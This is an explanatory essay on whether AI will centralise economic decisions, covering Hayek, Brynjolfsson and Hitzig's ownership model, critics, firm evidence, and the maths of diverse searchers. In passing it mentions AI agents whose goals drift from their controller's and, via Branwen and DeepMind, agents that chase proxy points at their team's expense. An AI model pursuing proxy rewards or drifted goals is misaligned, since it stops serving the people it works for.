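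If both managers give the two divisions equal weight, neither has a reason to exaggerate. Their reports are then fully accurate, and centralised and decentralised control perform equally well. The same would be true of AI copies that really shared the controller's goal, so there would be no reason in the model to leave decisions with them. If the agents' goals have drifted apart, the argument applies to them as it does to people. Even then, a controller might be able to avoid the problem, for instance by inspecting what an agent saw instead of relying on its unverified report, or by binding itself to a fixed rule for using reports. Alonso and colleagues note that in the standard theory, where an organisation can make such commitments, centralised decisions are never worse than decentralised ones.

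### Delay

Even a complete and honest report can be out of date by the time the centre acts on it. Hayek argues for leaving decisions to the person on the spot partly because only then will local knowledge be "promptly used". In the café example, suppose head office receives a perfect report, but conditions have changed since the manager sent it, and the correlation between conditions then and now is 0.9. Head office's expected loss is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, almost the same as from the noisy report. A given delay increases the expected loss more when conditions change faster.

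AI can shorten the time spent writing, reading and deciding, which makes up most of the delay in human organisations, but it can't make signals travel faster than light. A message through optical fibre takes nearly 30 milliseconds to get from London to New York, and the reply takes just as long. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several cases in which delays of this size matter. Trading firms gain by running their programs on computers beside an exchange's, and a drone in combat may have to respond within milliseconds. The drone may also lose its connection.

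Mars is the extreme case, because it is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres from Earth and a signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel that distance. A rover that signals Earth for instructions therefore waits between 6 and 45 minutes for a reply, even if someone answers at once. If its wheels begin to slip, it has to decide for itself whether to stop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give 4.3 to 21 minutes for the round trip, but those look like one-way times.

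The rover is still mostly under central control. Its operators choose where it should go and can change its instructions with the next message. Communication delay is a reason to have a decision-maker on the spot, and a copy of the central AI could do that job as well as an independent agent could. But the centre cannot overrule a decision that takes effect before its objection arrives. It can influence such decisions only beforehand, by choosing and instructing the agent.

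## How AI changes which decisions a headquarters should take

A head office shouldn't necessarily take its managers' decisions, even if it can learn everything they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig analyse who should decide in terms of ownership. They build on a theory of the firm that Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore set out in 1986 and 1990, in which whoever owns a machine may decide anything about its use that no contract covers. A head office that owns a café's ovens therefore has the final say over them.

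### Who should own the ovens

The model has a head office and two managers, each with a café. The three first agree whether head office will own both cafés or each manager will own hers. Each then makes investments that no contract can specify. For example, a manager might master a cuisine that is popular in her neighbourhood, and nobody could write down in advance how well she has to know it. Finally, the business makes money, and the three divide it.

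They divide it by a rule called the Shapley value. Each of the three receives the average of what they would add by joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join one at a time. A manager who could run a decent café alone therefore gets more than one who couldn't, even though all three work together.

Each party bears the full cost of its own investment and receives only part of the return, so all three invest too little. In the equations, ownership matters only because it changes how much of the return each one gets. Once everyone has invested, the three make the best joint use of both cafés, whoever owns them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also write that a central owner can choose actions that fit together, but in their model separate owners would coordinate the bread order just as well.

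The better arrangement depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ ≥ 1, is the factor by which an investment becomes more valuable when head office directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share (from 0 to 1) of an investment's value that a manager could realise with her café but without head office.

Suppose a manager spends an extra day learning what people nearby like to eat. The day would add £100 if she and head office had only her café to work with. With an α of 0.2, it would add £20 if she worked alone. With a λ of 1.5, it would add £150 if she and head office had both cafés.

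Under either kind of ownership, she gets a third of what the day adds when all three parties work together, so that part doesn't affect the comparison. If she owns her café, she also gets a sixth of the £100, and half of the £20 because she arrives before head office in half of the possible orders. Together these come to £26.67. If head office owns both cafés, she could earn nothing alone, but she gets a sixth of the £150, which is £25, so she has slightly less reason to spend the day learning. The amounts under the two kinds of ownership would be equal if λ were 1.6.

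Proposition 1 generalises this calculation. Central ownership produces a larger total surplus if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. When head office owns the cafés, it always has at least as much reason to invest, and above this threshold the managers have more reason to invest. The threshold is 1.6 when α is 0.2, and any gain from coordination is enough when α is zero.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At λ = 1.5, the managers invest a little less under central ownership, but head office invests more, and its extra investment may be worth more than the investment lost from the managers.

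### When knowledge can move

In the example so far, head office could run a café without knowing anything about the neighbourhood. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next treat each manager's local knowledge as a separate asset and assume that a café is worthless to anyone without the knowledge that goes with it.

Suppose only the manager can hold this knowledge. A head office that owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side then cannot use the other café, so the £150 in the example falls back to £100. The manager's reward is £16.67 if head office owns her café and still £26.67 if she owns it. Head office has the same incentive to invest whoever owns the café. So if local knowledge cannot be transferred, the managers should own the cafés, however large λ is (Proposition 2). This is Hayek's conclusion, derived here from incentives to invest.

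If AI can turn a manager's knowledge into data, head office can own both the café and the knowledge, and Proposition 1 applies again. Transferable knowledge removes the guarantee in favour of the managers, but it doesn't show that head office should own the cafés. With α at 0.2 and λ at 1.5, the sufficient condition for central ownership fails even if every manager's knowledge can be transferred at no cost.

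### When the centre can process more

A head office may own more cafés than it can think about. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N cafés, of which head office can process only K, and they assume that the managers are alike. Proposition 3 states that central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés, α at 0.2 and a head office that can process five of them, λ must exceed about 2.49, meaning coordination must make investments about two and a half times as valuable. If AI lets head office process all ten, the threshold drops to about 1.24. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think K is already rising. By 2025 a language model could take in hundreds of pages at once, or even a couple of thousand, and look up further facts as needed.

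The drop from 2.49 to 1.24 depends heavily on the formula's assumption that a café head office owns but cannot process adds nothing to what its manager and head office could do as a pair. If head office could intervene selectively, leaving such a café to carry on as before, the threshold would be 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1), or about 1.49 for a head office that can process five cafés out of ten. An overstretched head office does badly in Proposition 3 largely because it cannot leave alone the cafés it cannot process.

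### What the model leaves out

In the model, separate ownership helps only by giving managers more reason to invest. This may not matter for AI agents, because copies that really shared the controller's goal would learn as much about each neighbourhood as was worth learning, whoever owned the ovens. The thresholds would then be irrelevant, because a controller with enough processing capacity could get the best possible result from central ownership. Unless their agents could write contracts that covered the investments, separate controllers would still invest too little, since each would receive only part of the return.

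Brynjolfsson and Hitzig doubt that such contracts could ever be complete. More situations arise than anyone can list in advance, and interactions between machines add to them. They suggest that AI agents may therefore need the right to act on their own when something unforeseen happens. A controller could give copies this discretion while keeping the final say.

The managers in the model also cannot do business with each other unless head office takes part, so independent cafés cannot use AI to coordinate among themselves. Allowing this would change the result modestly with two cafés. If the managers could get the same coordination multiplier by working together directly, and α were 0.2, the threshold for central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 1.75.

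A larger omission from the model is exploration. In the model, more investment always produces more output, and everyone knows how much more. Two managers who master the same cuisine count for as much as two who master different ones, and neither learns from the other's failures. So even if λ is far above the threshold, we can't infer from the result whether the cafés would keep trying different dishes under one owner, or what would be lost if they stopped.

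### Cookies, satellites and chain stores

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at its headquarters and used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

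Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale. From 1987 it linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, so headquarters could see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 it had a system that generated restocking orders for each store and shared sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters, each responsible for a category of goods, decided what every store would sell.

Retailing as a whole has also become more concentrated. Businesses with a single shop accounted for roughly half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies, some of them Brynjolfsson's own, which found that firms that spend heavily on information technology grow larger, much more in sales than in staff.

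Mrs. Fields and Walmart show that even fairly simple technology can move decisions from a shop to a headquarters. Rising market concentration is weaker evidence. When chains replace independent shops, fewer people have the final say, but market shares don't show how much a chain's store managers still decide or whether computers caused its growth. Nearly all of these changes also came before language models. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and they leave it to later research to test whether firms centralise their decisions after adopting AI.

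Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss forces that could keep decisions local. Besides rare cases and communication delays, they mention skills that depend on the body and on reading other people, such as noticing a brief change in someone's expression. Laws can stop mergers, keep data from being pooled, or require a licensed professional to approve a decision. People may simply want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. They add that centralisation may not advance steadily, because local decisions are especially valuable in periods of turbulence and innovation. The arrival of powerful AI could well be such a period.

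### Knowledge can also flow outwards

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same technology could move decisions away from headquarters. He points out that a franchise's head office often has more tacit knowledge than its outlets. Head office understands marketing and supply chains, while much of the outlets' work is already written down in the franchise manual. If AI can extract tacit knowledge, it can extract head office's too. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain, and might no longer need the chain.

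Goldfarb also expects AI to give individuals abilities that used to require a whole department. He cites an experiment on product innovation in which individuals who used AI performed as well as teams that did not.

Both arguments amount to a rise in α. If AI lets a manager achieve half of an investment's value on her own instead of a fifth, the threshold in the two-café model rises from 1.6 to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI can have this effect when a headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, though they think central ownership will still prevail where coordination matters a lot. In slides for a 2025 workshop, they answer "maybe" to the suggestion that AI could strengthen the periphery as much as the centre, then cite tests in which one AI agent outperformed a group of agents. Those tests have little bearing on the objection, because a single controller could use either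 setup, and so could each of many controllers.

Goldfarb sees online marketplaces as a way to coordinate without central decisions. Amazon and Shopify give small sellers tools for payments, logistics and analysis, while the sellers decide what business to be in. He also mentions a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that one person with AI could run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take this as a sign of centralisation, but Goldfarb thinks it could equally be a sign of radical decentralisation. It could be both, since each company would have a single controller and the economy could have thousands of such companies.

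All of this depends on who gets access to AI. Goldfarb expects access to spread quickly, as it did with personal computers and the internet, provided that several developers keep competing. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. American public companies that had bought it were larger and more valuable than those that had not, and spent more on research. Within the organisations that bought it, though, people in all sorts of jobs and at every level used it, and those early in their careers sent many more messages than their seniors. The study covers a single product, so some companies it counts as non-adopters may use a competitor's. Junior employees who draft proposals with AI may also still need just as many signatures to get them approved.

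Goldfarb doesn't assume that wider access would be good overall. The same tools could help more people carry out cyberattacks or spread misinformation.

### What the centre might do with the knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare arrangements by the total surplus they produce, regardless of who receives it. Acemoglu, in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, is more concerned with what a central authority would do with its information. He discusses the famine that killed five million people in Ukraine in the early 1930s, arguing that Stalin knew enough to allocate grain properly but used that knowledge to take as much of it as he could. Better information at the centre would not have helped the people who starved. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share part of this worry, warning that firms with concentrated economic power can lobby more effectively and that some of them also control what the public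 reads.

Acemoglu also objects that Hayek was writing as much about how information arises as about how people use it, so a machine that processed all the existing data would answer only part of his argument. Acemoglu thinks that keeping the economy decentralised may require more regulation, because the few companies that lead AI development already make a business of centralising information. Many of Hayek's admirers have instead concluded that markets should be left alone.

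A more recent paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), suggests that central knowledge could reduce the supply of new knowledge it depends on. In their model, people put less effort into learning when AI gives them good personal advice. If the advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds strongly enough, the general knowledge that they produce and share eventually disappears. Beyond a certain point, more accurate advice therefore makes society worse off. The Brynjolfsson–Hitzig model instead treats local knowledge as an asset that each manager already has and that nobody needs to keep producing after head office has acquired it. The knowledge-collapse result depends on human effort, so it would apply less to a business in which AI agents did the learning too.

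### What firms have done so far

There is little direct evidence on how adopting AI changes where in a firm decisions are made. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on AI in the workplace, found only nine pieces of such evidence.

*Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, examined an older technology, predictive analytics (software that makes forecasts from past data). It compared the software's use at more than 25,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015. When headquarters decided what data to gather, it also tended to delegate less of the other decision-making, and more of the plants' employees knew their numerical targets. This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction, although companies that already preferred central control may have been more eager to buy the software.

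British evidence on AI points the other way, at least for decisions about new products. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a government survey to compare firms that used AI in 2023 with firms that thought it applicable but had not tried it. Among 574 firms with more than one site, those that decided on new products only at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that let individual sites decide, after allowing for differences in size, industry, productivity and quality of management. Roughly a third of the firms compared used AI, so the gap is not trivial. Whether headquarters controlled hiring or investment made no statistically significant difference.

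Coyle and colleagues suspect that people close to the work are better at seeing where AI would be useful, so the result may reflect the value of local knowledge. They caution against treating it as causal. Strong competition, or large differences between a company's sites, might lead it both to delegate and to adopt AI. The survey shows which firms adopt AI, but not what happens to their managers' authority afterwards. A firm could adopt AI through local initiative, and its headquarters could then use it to take over local decisions.

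Theory doesn't clearly predict the British result. In a model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises, centralised firms are more likely than decentralised ones to automate tasks within their divisions. Both findings can be true, since a firm may automate a routine task without letting anyone look for new uses of AI.

Startups can organise themselves around AI from the beginning. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares startups that did so with others of the same age and industry. Those built around AI had 25% fewer staff, their share of managers was about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were flatter by half a level of seniority. Their smaller staff is weak evidence against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction of larger firms, because headcount is a poor measure of size when software does much of the work, and investors valued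 the two groups about equally. Fewer managers could mean that engineers make more of the decisions, or that the founder makes them all with the help of AI.

The payments company Block is attempting a version of both. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia describe the plan in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. The essay was published in spring 2026, weeks after Block cut its staff by 40%, as Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Dorsey and Botha argue that middle managers mainly exist to pass information up and down. Block's employees work remotely, so their discussions, designs and decisions already leave written records. An AI system is supposed to turn these into a constantly updated picture of the company that everyone can consult. Specialists could then decide how to handle their own part of the work without waiting for a manager. One person might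 spend 90 days in charge of a single problem, such as merchants leaving, with authority to draw on several teams.

Information from across the company would thus flow outwards to individuals, much as Goldfarb expects. But the system would also make some decisions itself. If a restaurant was about to run short of cash, for example, it could put together and offer a loan, even if no product manager had planned such a product. People would still handle ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations and decisions where a mistake could be fatal to the company. Under this plan both the centre and individual employees would make more decisions, and the managers between them would make fewer. The essay reports no results yet, and Dorsey and Botha expect parts of the plan to break before they work.

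## Knowledge that appears only when someone acts

Block's system is supposed to learn from records of what people have said and done. Those records can't show for certain whether a dish that nobody has cooked will sell. The café manager doesn't know either, so she can't tell head office. The knowledge will exist only after someone puts the dish on a menu and customers respond.

Witt's *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) distinguishes two claims in Hayek's case for free markets: that competition makes the best use of knowledge scattered through society, and that it creates new knowledge. AI that turns scattered knowledge into data weakens the first claim, but the second could hold even if central decision-makers received perfect reports from every business instantly.

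In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that competition is worthwhile because it uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. He pointed out that nobody would hold a race or a poetry prize if they knew in advance who would win. Likewise, if someone really knew everything that economists call "data", competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to it. The facts it uncovers include which things count as goods at all, which textbook models take as given.

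The Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won't fix central planning* uses the Sony Walkman as an example. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. Sony's surveys consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, and the rest of the company objected, but Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. According to the essay, no amount of data about what people said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because its existence helped create the desire for it.

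The essay also retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother has tried everything to soothe a teething child when a salesman comes to the door with a colourful toy for five dollars. The child loves it. The mother then sees that the toy is just some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her own kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't acted on them. She lacked what Kirzner calls alertness, which he thinks successful entrepreneurs have.

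People who use such examples to argue that markets are needed tend to claim at once that some results can be learned only by trial, that the people who run the trials must bear the loss when they fail, and that those people must be rivals. A single controller can also run trials, so the case for decentralised control rests on the other two claims.

### Trials under one controller

A head office that wants to know whether a dish will sell can put it on the menu in two of its ten cafés and compare the takings. Lange's planning board was meant to learn in a similar way. Boettke, Candela and Truitt quote a summary by the economist Robert Heilbroner in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*. In his summary, the board doesn't need to know beforehand what people want, because it can tell whether a price is wrong just by watching the stocks in its warehouses.

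The board discovers prices for goods that already exist, which is a much smaller task than discovering the Walkman. But a single controller can also try new goods, as Morita did at Sony. He had enough authority to override his company's objections, and Sony would not have made the Walkman if each of his colleagues had held a veto. The example is good evidence that surveys can't replace trials, but it doesn't support the idea that the person running the trial must control only a small part of the system.

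A head office that lets each restaurant manager choose one dish a month is using knowledge it doesn't have, as in the argument that one controller can copy whatever many controllers do. Hayek would object that in any organisation only the knowledge of the people who run it can have an effect, but that seems wrong for an organisation that delegates.

Alertness doesn't obviously need separate controllers either. Kirzner's story is a problem for a planner who collects facts and waits, because the mother's facts would have gone unused at head office just as they did in her kitchen. It is less of a problem for a controller that sends out ten thousand AI agents to look for things people might like. Agents that are all copies may overlook the same opportunities, but this comes from their lack of diversity, and separate controllers who rent the same model would have the same problem.

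AI could also make some trials unnecessary. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli describes the idea of having a neural network simulate the economy hundreds of times a second, so that a planner makes its errors in the simulation instead of in the shops. The simulation would only be as good as its model of how people react to things they have never seen. A better model of customers might have been more accurate than Sony's surveys. But separate controllers can use AI to make the same predictions, so better prediction reduces the need for trials under both centralised and decentralised control.

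### Who bears the loss

The Cosmos essay gives two reasons for wanting decision-makers to have something to lose. The first is that it makes them pay closer attention. A bank manager listens carefully to a borrower because she could lose her reputation over a bad loan. The essay accepts that training by reward might give an AI system an equivalent of this, but doubts that the system would become as sensitive as the manager, because she has to weigh obligations that no single score captures. However, an agent that really shared the controller's goal would care about a bad loan as much as the controller did, even with no money of its own at stake.

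The other reason is that losses limit mistakes. An entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, while a society that dismantles its price system makes a single bet it can't reverse. Losses can force a business to close even if its owner still believes in it. Suppose a café built around an unpopular idea loses £30,000 a year. An independent owner with £20,000 to spend has to close after eight months. If the café belongs to a chain whose other nine cafés each make a £10,000 profit a year, the chain still makes £60,000, and head office can keep the tenth café open for as long as it likes.

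That is sometimes an advantage. If the idea needed two years to catch on, only the chain would find out. But nothing outside head office forces the chain to stop a bad trial. Head office could give the café a fixed budget and close it when the money ran out, which would work if it kept to the rule. Separate ownership stops bad trials more reliably, although a lender or a government may rescue an independent owner too.

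So for AI agents, bearing the loss matters less as a motive for effort than as a limit that the person running the trial can't waive. A single controller can set a similar limit, but it can also lift that limit later.

### What rivals add

A rival can try something that everyone else thinks is a mistake. Hayek warned that discovery will fail if a majority can prevent a few people from experimenting. He was thinking of public opinion in poor countries, but a single controller has the same power to prevent experiments.

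A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay points out that when a startup succeeds, a big firm often already had the necessary tools, and employees who had thought of competing in the same way. Those employees are frequently the ones who leave to found the startup. The reader concludes that AI could help big firms judge their own ideas and so replace some "doing" with "planning". That may be right, but the same cases show why being able to leave is useful. The firm misjudged the idea, which survived because its supporters could take it somewhere the firm had no say. Similarly, if Morita had trusted his surveys, another manufacturer could still have made a Walkman. If there were only one controller in the world, an employee who disagreed with it would have nowhere to take the idea.

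Rivals also force improvements to spread. Hayek argued that when some people succeed with new methods, others have to imitate them, and that no commands could match this "impersonal coercion". This advantage looks weaker for AI than it did in 1968, because a controller could install a better method in every copy at once. But the coercion Hayek described also acts on the people in charge. If a café owner has always dismissed a dish and her customers leave for a café across the street that sells it, she has to reconsider or close. A central controller would face that kind of pressure only from something outside it.

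### Complete planning and partial centralisation

Several economists use the discovery argument to reject "technosocialism", a planned economy run with modern computing. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that advances in computation cannot replace competitive discovery in a market. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) reports that Phelan and Wenzel reached the same conclusion in a 2023 paper, and agrees with them. Davidson writes that AI is good at collating existing information, but that new knowledge comes from people acting with a purpose in a particular setting.

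That is a reasonable objection to a central computer that solves equations, but a weaker one to AI agents that act. An agent that opens a shop, sets prices and watches what sells produces new knowledge just as a human shopkeeper does, regardless of who ultimately controls it.

Martinelli tries to rule this out by asking who would carry out the trials. Martinelli sorts agents into active, reactive and proactive kinds. A speed camera is active. A chess program is reactive, because it can choose how to pursue a goal but not which goal to pursue. Proactive agents set new goals, as entrepreneurs have to do. When an entrepreneur decides to import copper, traffic in the Suez Canal becomes relevant to her only because of that decision. Martinelli holds that only individual humans can be proactive, since an AI system's goals always come from its developers, training data or users.

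But Martinelli's entrepreneurs also start from a general aim, profit, and invent smaller goals to reach it. An AI agent told to make a profit can decide to import copper too. In a footnote, Martinelli dismisses the possibility that more general AI could become proactive, on the assumption that such AI is impossible in principle. That is a strong assumption given what AI agents now do. Even if Martinelli were right about machines, this would mean that humans must set the goals. A thousand AI controllers would then fail as badly as one, but Morita would not have this problem if he had a million AI agents to carry out his ideas.

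In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood reject the Austrian economists' conclusion more directly. They argue that technological advances do affect whether socialist planning is feasible.

Martinelli argues against complete planning, which would require the planner of a town of a thousand people to give each person the exact car they would have chosen in a free market. Another reader of the Cosmos essay accepts the whole discovery argument and agrees that society won't become totally planned, but says it could still become dramatically more centralised. The reader compares an ant colony with a human body. Local units do most of the work in both, but the body centralises information far more, and AI could make society more like a body.

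This reply seems correct. Davidson holds that planning inside a company works only if outside markets supply it with prices, and that would be true whether an economy had three giant firms or three million small ones. The discovery argument is a reason to have more than one controller, but it doesn't establish how many are needed.

Hayek doubted that anyone could test the value of competition where it matters, which is when the facts aren't known in advance, because an experimenter couldn't tell how many of them competition had missed. The simulated economy in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) shows the difficulty, since its list of goods is fixed and there are no new products to find. Its planner had an average loss of 0.10 on a combined score of eleven harms, against 0.31 for a market of 140 firms and 0.27 for a market with extra hedging.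 However, the program assigns firms to industries at random, which left 61 of the 150 industries without any firm in a typical run, and no firm can enter an empty industry. The planner supplies all 150 and gives priority to essential goods, which the score rewards. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Fernández Salguero points out all of these advantages and concludes that the result doesn't show planning to be better.

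### A test that the controller cannot overrule

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* offers a different reason to keep rivals, one that applies even to a controller that runs many trials. Branwen begins by noting that firms plan well internally. Planning extracts far more information from each experience than a market does. A bankrupt company learns only that it failed, not which of its billions of decisions were wrong. Similarly, in machine learning, a program that builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it can succeed at the simple task of balancing a pole after about ten attempts, while standard methods that learn from results alone may still struggle after 10,000.

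Internal planning can fail because it aims at a substitute for what matters. A company might track its number of daily users when it ultimately needs profits. If more users no longer means more profit, its planning gets better and better at achieving the wrong goal. Branwen therefore describes successful systems as having two levels, with a fast internal process that does most of the learning and a slow outside test that removes or alters the internal processes that have gone wrong.

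DeepMind used this design to train 30 AI agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Within each match, the agents learned from points for things like taking flags, which gave them frequent feedback. But an agent can collect points while its team loses. After each set of matches, a second process compared the agents by who had won and replaced the weaker ones with altered versions of the stronger ones. It also adjusted how much each agent valued the different kinds of points. Without that second process, Branwen says, the agents might have ended up playing for themselves.

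Profit and loss does the same job for companies, though slowly and unreliably. Sears, for example, took decades to fail. Successful companies also can't reproduce themselves, because a new division rarely inherits whatever made its parent good, so the market can't build on its winners as evolution does. Branwen expects this to change as firms turn into software that can be copied exactly. AI would then strengthen the outside test, provided several firms still competed. Branwen thinks reliance on the test can and should shrink as planning improves, but not to zero while the internal goals still differ from the real ones.

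A controller with no rivals can't go bankrupt in the ordinary way, so something else would have to correct its mistakes. Physical failure could correct some of them, since a badly designed bridge falls down no matter who ordered it. In engineering and much of medicine, physical tests may be all the outside testing a controller needs, but they don't show whether anyone wanted the bridge.

Customers could supply some of the missing information. If one head office owned every café, it could still learn from unsold soup that people preferred the pie. But it could compare only the dishes it had chosen to offer, and people who disliked all of them could do little except eat at home.

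The controller could also set up rivals, for example by dividing the cafés into two chains and closing whichever did worse. DeepMind's 30 agents were all under one controller, so the method can work, but it requires the controller to let the result stand. In an example from Branwen's essay, the surgeon Paul Brand tried to make gloves and socks that would warn patients who couldn't feel pain that they were about to injure themselves. The patients ignored the warnings. When Brand's team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. A controller with the final say over its own tests can likewise suspend them whenever a favourite project is about to fail. It could prevent this by giving a court or an electorate the final say on closing projects, but control would then be less centralised.

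A controller of the whole world would also have no other society to compare its results with. Hayek's evidence for competition was that societies that used it had discovered more than those that didn't. If the controller's internal measures drifted away from what people needed, nobody could find this out by seeing another society do better.

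## Why different searchers find more than copies of one searcher

With any number of controllers, what their trials discover also depends on how much the agents running the trials differ. Differences help in two ways. Suppose head office asks all ten café managers to forecast how many customers will come on Saturday. Some guess too high and others too low, so the average of their forecasts is usually more accurate than a single forecast. But if each manager is looking for a new dish, the chain needs only the best of the ten, which is more likely to be very good if the managers look in different places.

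### Averaging forecasts

Say that each of N forecasts has an error with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The error of the average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. With M independent managers it would be σ²/M. The two are equal when

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

so M is the effective number of independent judges. Ten managers with an error correlation of 0.7 count as 10/7.3, or about 1.37. A hundred count as 1.42, and no number of them can count as more than 1/ρ, which is 1.43. A chain that wants better forecasts would therefore do better to make its forecasters less alike than to add more of them. If it reduced ρ to 0.3, ten managers would count as 2.7, nearly twice as many as an unlimited supply of managers at 0.7.

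### Searching for the best

For search, treat the quality of each manager's new dish as a draw from a normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here ρ is the correlation between the qualities of any two managers' dishes. Each quality then splits into a shared part and a part of the manager's own:

Xᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) Yᵢ,

where Z is the same for everyone and the Yᵢ are independent. Since everyone has the same Z, the best dish is the one with the largest Yᵢ. Z is zero on average, so the expected best of n dishes is √(1 − ρ) times what n independent managers would reach.

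| Managers | Expected best if independent | Expected best if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.37 |

So ten managers with a correlation of 0.7 do about as well as three independent ones, and it would take about 240 of them to match ten independent ones. Unlike averaging, search has no ceiling as long as ρ is below 1, but each extra manager adds less, and if ρ is 1, extra managers add nothing.

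The shared part also makes bad luck worse. About one time in six, Z is at least one standard deviation below average, perhaps because all the managers have misunderstood what customers want. Then the best of ten dishes at 0.7 is, on average, no better than an ordinary dish from one manager.

Similar searchers can still be the better choice if they are good enough. The ten correlated managers catch up if their average dish is 0.70 standard deviations better, which is the gap between 1.54 and 0.84. If one AI model is far more capable than the alternatives, ten agents running it may beat ten different agents. If agents are cheap, a controller could also run 240 similar ones instead of ten different ones. That would work better when searching for mathematical proofs than for lunch dishes, because each extra dish needs a kitchen and customers.

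The value 0.7 is only an example, and the real figure for a set of AI agents has to be measured. Both formulas assume that everyone is equally able and that every pair is equally alike. The search formula also assumes that somebody can tell which result is best.

### Landscapes with many peaks

Most search works by improving on an earlier attempt, so treating each result as a lucky draw leaves something out. Researchers often picture this improvement as climbing in a landscape, where each possible solution is a place, its height is its value, and similar solutions are close together.

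Suppose a manager improves a creamy soup by changing one ingredient at a time and keeping each change that customers like. Eventually no single change helps. A soup with coconut milk and lime would sell better, but replacing the cream with coconut milk alone makes the soup worse, and adding lime alone curdles the cream. She would have to make both changes at once. Her recipe is a local peak, which means it is better than any recipe one change away but not the best recipe possible.

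A copy that starts with the same soup and follows the same rule will stop at the same peak. Another manager, even one who is no better at cooking, might do better because he starts with a different soup or is used to changing ingredients in pairs.

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) uses a standard landscape of this kind. A solution is a string of fifteen digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 32,768 solutions, and a lone searcher changes one digit at a time. In the simple version, each digit adds to the value independently of the rest, so there is only one peak. Groups eventually found it whatever method they used, and the methods differed only in speed. In a complex version, the effect of each digit depends on seven others, and groups could get stuck on one of several local peaks. Differences between searchers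 should matter most on problems of the second type, where a good searcher can stop before finding the best solution.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page tried to prove that such differences can matter more than ability, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They consider a finite set of solutions, X, and a function V that gives the value of each. One solution, x*, is better than all the others. A problem-solver is a rule φ that starts from any solution x and stops at a solution φ(x), which is never worse than x. Running the rule again from φ(x) changes nothing. A group works in relay, with each member starting where the previous one stopped.

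The theorem makes three more assumptions:

- Every problem-solver fails to reach x* from at least one starting point.
- For any solution other than x*, at least one problem-solver will move away from it.
- One problem-solver has a higher average result than any other, taken over all starting points.

Hong and Page conclude that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the same size made up of the best individual performers from a larger random pool.

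The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with a die. Suppose each of the six faces stands for a different problem-solver, and number 1 is the best. Fifty throws choose a random group of fifty, which has about a 99.9% chance of including all six problem-solvers. If it does, another can continue whenever one gets stuck, so together they always reach x*. Now suppose we throw the die 10,000 times and pick the fifty best performers from the results. Number 1 will come up far more than fifty times, so all fifty will be copies of number 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, fifty copies do exactly as well as one, so they sometimes fail to reach x*.

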